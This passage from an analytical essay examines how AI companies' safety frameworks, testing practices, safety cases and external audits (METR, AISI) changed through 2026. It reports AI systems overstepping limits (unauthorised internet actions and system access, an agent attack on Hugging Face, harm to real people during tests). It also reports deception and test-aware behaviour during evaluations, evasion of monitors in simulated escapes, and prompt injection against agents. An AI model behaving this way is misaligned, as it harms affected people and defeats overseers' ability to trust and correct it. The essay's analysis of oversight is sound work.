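Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The article noted that persuasiveness is not dangerous in itself, and that researchers had used chatbots to make people question conspiracy theories. This is a reason to interpret the test results carefully, but less clearly a reason to stop requiring the tests.

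Google DeepMind's first framework scheduled tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The February 2025 version replaced this schedule with regular testing at no fixed interval. It raised the standard in one respect, by requiring a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a dangerous level. Like the other two companies, DeepMind wrote that its conduct might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. Later revisions covered manipulation, models that pursue goals of their own, and the use of models inside the company.

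In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The experts thought that these companies and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and that this "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They wanted measurable thresholds and a named body with the power to stop a release. The institute campaigns against AI risks, so it is not neutral, but the documents largely support its description. The grades are based on evidence collected up to 3 June, before some of the strictest decisions of 2026.

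### Models that resemble earlier ones, and shorter tests

All three companies require less evidence for a new model that is similar to one they have already examined, because starting from scratch with every small update would waste a great deal of effort. The FAA did much the same with new versions of the 737.

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic will "likely analyze similar models collectively rather than individually" and explain why it grouped them. It publishes a separate analysis at release only if a model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analysed. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every new frontier model, but it covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report and told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. DeepMind's framework also focuses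 on its most powerful models and on exceptional jumps in capability.

Small increases in capability can add up without triggering new tests, depending on which earlier model a company uses for comparison. Suppose a company repeats its full tests only after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and then makes two increases of 3.9 times each. If it compares each model with the one before, neither increase triggers a test, even though the final model has about 15 times the original's effective compute. The second increase does trigger one if the company compares each model with the last one it fully tested, as Anthropic's current wording provides. This is an advantage over a chain of approvals like the 737's, but Anthropic still has to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable.

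Anthropic also uses the record of its earlier models as evidence about new ones. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that "experience with prior Anthropic models" makes a severe hidden flaw in a new model's goals unlikely. This service history deserves some weight because the company trains successive models in similar ways. But the report also lists the possibility that models "might change suddenly with scale" among its limitations, and in that case the older models would be a poor guide. Such a record should be used alongside other evidence, and Anthropic does offer the claim with three others, including one based on tests of the new models themselves.

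Much less is known about how long companies spend on testing. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Testers had told the *Financial Times* that they now got days to test a new model, while some had been given six months for GPT-4. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

That could be true for some dangers. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs, which they can do overnight with enough computers. Other tests cannot be hurried, such as finding out whether a chatbot helps novices in a biology laboratory, which means watching novices work for weeks. The length of a review is therefore a poor measure of the evidence in general, but a review that lasts only days has to rely on an earlier model's results for the slow tests or leave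 them out.

### When companies asked for more

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. This was a rare case of a government requiring more than the developer's own framework did.

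By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases or giving new models to selected partners first. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) attributes some of Anthropic's changes to security tests in which Claude models, running without their normal safeguards, acted on the live internet without permission. Anthropic moved teams to other work and required them to meet security criteria before returning. One of the failures was partly human error, because an outside contractor had set up the test environment wrongly.

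Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive than earlier ones and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. In November, in its post *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

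This is good evidence of a higher standard, because dropping a product weeks before its launch hurts a company. The decision also concerned the model's conduct, whereas the 2023 framework had dealt mainly with capabilities, so OpenAI was now demanding a kind of evidence it had hardly asked for before. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and it would help to know whether that model met the standard its predecessor had failed.

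On 10 November Anthropic told investors that, "based on what we expect from future models", it had met its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Under the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, so a year at the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

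Anthropic did nearly the opposite of NASA, which waited for damage before it worried about the O-rings. Anthropic had good reason not to wait. It admitted in the same filing that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it had happened. The evaluator METR also calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's August report, which in the policy's example would be about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself appear to have met the threshold. That is consistent with the filing, which concerned the company's overall rate of progress.

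But meeting the stricter trigger now commits Anthropic to less. The old policy required it to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals, even when a model crossed only a lower research threshold. The current policy requires it to carry out plans for security, monitoring and outside review, while the strong safety argument remains a recommendation for the industry. Zinner also points out that readers cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic has not published enough of them.

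On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It had also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Only a month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had interpreted the company's share filing to mean that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

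The policy does not seem to have required this pause. Since April the text has made clear only that Anthropic remains free to pause when it sees fit, so it is also free to resume. Anthropic's chief executive still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for laws that would slow everyone down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause somewhat weakens Anthropic's February argument that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because nine months later the company judged that it could hold back models on its own. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although one day's trading is little evidence of what a long delay would cost.

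### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers do not need permission to release a model, so the Act is closer to American car regulation than to drug approval.

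The delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerns a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It would move these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards were late, not that regulators had gained experience with the systems.

The code of practice for complying with European law on general-purpose models has its own version of the changed-product rule. It lets developers do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have fully assessed. The developer must have examined the earlier model properly, a condition that was not met with MCAS.

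The law may also have affected how companies write their frameworks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. A company that can be penalised for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, or to keep its legal duties in a separate document. Anthropic now handles legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU Act. Separate documents also let a company go beyond the law in its voluntary policy without legal risk. OpenAI describes its approach in roughly this way.

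### Rehberger's argument about AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger argued in 2025 that the AI industry was repeating what Vaughan had found at NASA. He was writing about AI agents, which can act for a user, for example by sending email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent may obey them. Security researchers have known about this attack, called prompt injection, for years but have not found a reliable fix.

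In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, as quoted by the software developer Willison, Rehberger argues that companies let agents take increasingly consequential actions based on untrusted text. Usually nothing goes wrong, and people then relax or remove human checks because "it worked last time". They confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison had worried for some time that nobody would care about the problem until it caused a spectacular loss.

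The reasoning about evidence is right, and the case is in one way worse than the shuttle's. An attacker, unlike cold weather, can wait until agents control something worth stealing, so a clean record from when agents controlled very little is almost no evidence about later risk.

It is harder to show that familiarity is the cause. Normalization of deviance requires a standard to depart from, and the industry never agreed on one for how much an agent may do unsupervised. Convenience is a simpler explanation. An agent that stops every minute to ask permission saves its user little time, so removing the questions makes the product better even if nobody has come to trust agents more. Competition gives companies another reason to remove them. Some users may also understand the risk and accept it, as they do when they drive.

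A company could tell these explanations apart by attacking its own agents at regular intervals and recording how often the attacks succeed. If it removed human checks only where the success rate had already fallen, the relaxation would be warranted. If it removed them while the rate stayed the same, either people had grown used to the risk or the company had decided the speed was worth the risk. Internal messages from the time would probably show which.

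### Competition, cost and badly written promises

Familiarity explains little of the change in the frameworks themselves. It tends to work through small, unannounced steps, whereas Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in one step and gave its reason. The models also weren't becoming familiar in the sense that mattered, since each new generation could do things earlier ones could not. Familiarity may have influenced less conspicuous parts of the process, such as the 2024 judgment that missed requirements had been harmless, or the appeal to experience with earlier models.

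Competition is the obvious alternative explanation, and all three companies cite it. It fits the timing of the clauses about rivals, but it doesn't explain as well why OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the autumn of 2026, when their rivals were as close as ever. They most likely did so because the evidence had become alarming. Anthropic's chief executive had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that risk prevention needed time to catch up with AI's capabilities. Companies may also want governments to make the decision for them. In June OpenAI argued that the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause.

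Some of the early commitments were also hard to apply. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI models, and note that existing standards mostly predate them. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for models that did not yet exist, based on tests that nobody had tried, so it would be surprising if all the rules had survived.

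This explanation accounts well for the changes to testing intervals and margins, but not for the end of the pause commitment, whose meaning was clear enough. It also raises a problem, because a company that may rewrite any rule it finds badly specified can always find fault with a rule it is about to break. Anthropic introduced its threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and had changed or clarified the definition four times by July 2026. The last revision included a note that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company now plans a further framework, on the pace of AI development, by that date. The company will have to explain in it how to measure that pace.

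## Safety cases and outside audits for AI models

A company that judges its own AI model can still write down its reasoning and let outsiders examine it. Google DeepMind calls such a document a safety case, and Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments since 2025. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let METR and other evaluators work inside the companies.

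Safety cases and outside audits for AI models are too new to have weakened over decades, as the proof required for copyright in photographs did. But some of the evidence they rely on goes out of date within months.

### How long each argument lasts

A developer can argue that its model cannot do a particular kind of harm, that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model would not try. The last argument covers only harm the model itself starts, because a model with good intentions may still help a user who deceives it.

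Anthropic combined all three arguments in its August 2026 risk report. It claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden flaw running through all of their behaviour. It also thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe caused by less pervasive flaws. But it rated those safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if a model did have a pervasive hidden flaw, so in that case it relies mainly on the flaw being absent.

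Inability is the easiest of the three to test, but the evidence for it goes out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that the best models complete in half of their attempts is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a certain disaster required a model to handle tasks four times as long as it can manage now, that margin would last about seven months at this pace. Even a 16-fold margin would last little more than a year.

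The remaining margin is also becoming harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but had to rely partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

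A company can improve its safeguards over time by adding monitors and restricting what a model may access, but they help only if the company uses them. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

Monitoring is also getting harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models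 were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

The argument that a model would not try to cause harm could in principle hold up longer than other safety arguments as models become more capable. If a developer knew how to train good goals reliably, a more capable model would be no more dangerous. In practice, the evidence comes largely from how models behave in tests and from experience with earlier models, and both are weaker evidence when the new model differs from the old ones.

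Relying on several arguments at once gives less protection than it seems to. If each of the three had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all three would fail together once in 1,000 cases. But a more capable model may be better at doing harm, evading monitors and recognising tests. If that raised each chance to one in five, all three would fail once in 125 cases, eight times as often. A single flaw could also defeat two of the arguments at once, as a fuel leak can stop both engines of an airliner.

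### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on bad goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

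METR had reasoned similarly a year earlier. In a review of Claude Opus 4, METR (2025) disagreed with Anthropic about whether its tests would reveal some kinds of bad reasoning. It still thought sabotage unlikely, because of "experience with previous models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4". If the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every 3.6 months between the two reviews, it grew about tenfold. The conclusion may have been correct both times, but it relied heavily on the models' limited capabilities, the argument that will stop holding soonest as models improve.

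A weak safety case can also pass because of evidence that emerges after a model's release. Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude. Reviewing this argument in May, METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

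METR was right to use all the evidence it had. But evidence that arrives after a release cannot have justified the release, and an absence of bad news also reassured NASA about the shuttle. Unlike NASA's reviewers, METR published its criticisms along with its agreement. The danger is that busy readers will remember only that every review found the risk low.

### Good behaviour when a model suspects a test

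In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations provide much of the evidence that a model would not try to cause harm.

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour in similar conditions is about 0.3%. But suppose the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them. If the worry is that it behaves well only when it suspects a test, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 are doubtful, because a model that can reason without writing its reasoning down may have suspected a test without anyone noticing.

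An honest model that could recognise an artificial scenario would produce the same 96% figure, so the figure is not evidence that the model is deceptive. A model might also treat much of its real work as a possible test, so its good behaviour could carry over, at least until it learned to tell tests from real work. But an honest model and a deceptive one would both pass, so passing does little to show which one the developer has.

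OpenAI also has models that can recognise safety tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. Besides running fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them. For a model that recognises tests, monitoring real work is the nearest equivalent to an unannounced restaurant inspection. But ordinary work seldom gives a model the chance to do something catastrophic. A clean record there may be as poor a guide to what the model would do with that chance as the space shuttle's warm-weather launches were to how its O-rings would perform in the cold.

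Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Nobody has proposed a way to calculate how much a good test record should count when the model may have recognised the tests.

### The criticism from safety engineers

People who write safety cases for aircraft and power stations have a more basic complaint, that AI safety cases rely too much on testing before release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reviewed published proposals for such cases and found that most concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe. The paper argues that no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are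 tested they do not crash".

Feakins and colleagues want developers to start the safety argument before training and continue it until they retire the model. A developer might explain what it removed from the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or why it rejected a design that would have hidden the model's reasoning. They also criticise a proposed argument that goes directly from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why the results support so strong a claim. Without this work, they warn, AI safety cases could become "paper safety", the same fault that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case.

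The comparison with engines is only partly fair. Engineers understand why a turbine blade doesn't break and can predict much of its behaviour from its design, but nobody can yet predict a model's goals from how a company trained it, so a safety case for a model has to rely more on tests. A longer document about design choices could also become another formality, since there is little evidence that safety cases work in the older industries either.

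Still, development records can reveal things that no test at release would. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists several episodes that Anthropic disclosed in August. In one, a production training run trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. In another, agents ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic's argument also covers whether its training processes could have produced a hidden flaw, which it rates "somewhat unlikely". This is close to what Feakins and colleagues ask for, and the cautious wording suggests that the company did not just write down the answer it wanted.

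### Who audits, and on what terms

METR has examined Anthropic under several sets of rules, and OpenAI has now agreed to its own.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
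| METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | An agreed scope for each of four organisations | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The terms in the last two rows come from the companies' own announcements, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

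The companies' formal powers over publication are a poor guide to how much the public learns. In October Anthropic had the power to block METR's review but removed nothing from it, though the reviewers had seen only one document. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed about two weeks later, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Evaluators with deeper access see more information that a company may want to keep private, so a better-informed audit can be harder for outsiders to check.

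In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

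Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom a bank cannot dismiss, but wrong that METR is no check at all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August the company was assembling transcripts to share with METR when it noticed a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. The set contained a fourth case of Claude gaining unauthorised access to a real system. Having to prepare for an outside review exposed the gap before METR had examined anything.

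The US government has also begun to ask for audits, though only through voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters, so the auditors may start work a month before they have those standards. This may not be a problem if they spend January learning how the companies work, but a company could also choose its auditor, agree a narrow scope and then treat the matter as settled.

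### The four assurance levels

"Audit" could mean any of these arrangements, from reading one report to working inside the company for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much an audit can prove.

At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and examine the organisation as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. At level 3, auditors would make still fewer assumptions. At level 4, they would verify the company's claims continuously and could rule out significant deception. Levels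 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

This assessment dates from January 2026, before the embedded arrangements existed. METR's access to Anthropic now looks closer to level 2, because it includes non-public data about the company's research as well as its models. OpenAI's assessors may each see too little to reach that level, because each has a separate scope.

The levels would make it harder for a company to pass off a brief test as a full audit. They would also discourage the common mistake of treating an auditor's silence about something as approval. But companies may treat a level as a target, and one that has reached level 2 may see little reason to let auditors look further. Several of the paper's authors also work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which stand to gain influence if companies need more auditing. That is no reason to dismiss the scheme, because few other people have done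 this work.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right approach yet. Cotra worked on an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. She argues that developers' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a company tested a model in March, but not whether its risk is "low" if nobody has agreed how to measure risk. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate specific questions and publish the evidence, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. This seems right for the hardest questions, but audits are more useful for simpler ones, such as whether a company switched on the monitoring it described.

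### Thresholds, expiring approvals and the burden of proof

A company that sets a threshold before seeing the results will find it harder to explain away a bad one. Anthropic specified its tests in advance in 2023 but stopped doing so a year later. The large developers still name the capabilities that worry them, but they mostly describe them in words rather than as scores. European and Californian rules let companies choose their own thresholds.

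A fixed threshold may hold back a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. Developers can also reasonably say that nobody knows where to set it. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defends the looser version of Anthropic's policy as necessary flexibility.

Vague thresholds have a drawback too, because it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations about future models. If a threshold can be crossed in July without anybody being sure until November, it gives little early warning. A company could keep most of its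 flexibility by fixing the tests and scores for one model at a time, and revising them only between models.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. No developer or government appears to have adopted this in full, though Anthropic's duty to publish a new risk report every three to six months is a partial version. In 2025, by contrast, the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Extending an assessment this way saves work if the scope is narrow, but a wide scope repeats the problem of the 737's inherited approval.

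The main problem with letting approvals expire is that reviews take time. METR published its November review 113 days after the July date that the review covered. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A thorough review can therefore expire at about the time it is published. Companies also adjust their systems constantly, and if every adjustment cancelled an approval, no system would stay approved for long.

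Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors could reduce the cost by giving each kind of finding a different expiry date. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest and are the most expensive to renew. Findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and those about who can stop a release last longest. Someone would still have to decide whether a change to the model was big enough to matter, preferably someone who does not work for the company.

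Another safeguard is to require anyone who wants less testing to justify it. European regulators required this of the manufacturers who wanted one pilot in the cockpit. The European code of practice for AI does so in part, because a developer that wants to test a new model less must show that the model is at least as safe as one already fully assessed. The White House accord does not appear to include such a rule, and American developers can generally drop a test without persuading anyone outside the company.

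This would add little work when a test is obviously useful, but it could leave a company running hundreds of obsolete ones, because proving that a test is worthless may take longer than running it. Staff would spend their time on old tests instead of designing better ones, which is a serious problem when models change this fast. One compromise would let a company freely replace a test with a new one that covers the same danger, and require a public reason only when it removes a test without replacing it.

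### Auditors, publication and incident reports

Neither the companies nor the US government has adopted rotation or independent payment for AI auditors. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, as in Gujarat's pollution audits before the experiment there. METR is a nonprofit that raises donations, so it should depend less on pleasing a client than Gujarat's auditors did. But it depends on Anthropic for access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a fee.

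Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. A levy on developers could fund a pool of auditors, with someone independent assigning them. But there are few auditors to assign. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a newcomer would need months to learn systems that keep changing. Every rotation would also give more people access to valuable secrets. Alternating two teams, which looked promising in the data on medical-device inspections, would be cheaper than always bringing in a new one, and each team could check some of the other's judgments.

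Companies have gone further in adopting publication without a veto than any other safeguard. In October, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR's embedded staff publish, and OpenAI's assessors publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay. The drawback is that rivals may learn something useful. Anthropic's objection to this is stronger than ordinary commercial secrecy, because if the redacted evidence really would speed up other developers, publishing it could increase the danger that the audit is meant to reduce.

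But a company could use the same objection to hide almost anything interesting. METR lists what it had to leave out and says whether its conclusions depended on it, which is a sensible minimum. A government body could go further and read the full version, since it has no model to sell. Cotra's point about judging the evaluators also applies here, because outsiders who see only a verdict cannot tell a careful auditor from one who is friendly to the company.

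The European AI Act already requires serious incidents to be reported, and California requires large developers to report critical ones to the state. Companies also disclose some incidents voluntarily. The value of a report depends on how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. After finding a fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automated checks sent 9.2 million of these, or about 2%, to Claude for closer review. Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

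Few companies will search on that scale unless they have to. A duty to report what they find can even discourage them from searching, since a company that doesn't search has nothing to report. Companies may also interpret an incident in their own favour. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of bad goals, but later walked the letter back, according to Mowshowitz.

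Outsiders can correct a company's account of an incident only if they get the data. The newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 of OpenAI's agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete records. The AI agents they used to analyse the transcripts repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident. Incident reporting therefore requires a right to inspect the underlying records and people who have time to read some of them themselves.

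### Whether weak tests are worth keeping

If early AI evaluations prove little, a company might lose little by dropping some of them. People usually take this argument less seriously than they should. The science is young, models recognise many of the tests, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. A long list of passed tests can also create false confidence, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

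Tests can do harm too. During one of AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It could resume most testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A dangerous test that produces little information is a good candidate for removal.

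A test that proves little when a model passes may show a great deal when the model fails. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A dangerous model passes a certain test 95% of the time, because it usually recognises the test, and a safe one passes 99% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 9.6%, while a failure raises it to about 36%. Someone who had seen only passes might drop the test as useless, and would then miss a failure that should have stopped a release.

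Whether a company should drop a test also depends on how it uses the money and time it saves. Replacing ten tests that every model recognises as tests with one realistic exercise would probably be an improvement, but dropping them just to release a model two weeks sooner would not. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, so even imperfect tests can change a decision. Before removing a test, a developer could plant a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the test finds it. If the test repeatedly misses the flaw, there is a good case for removing the test.
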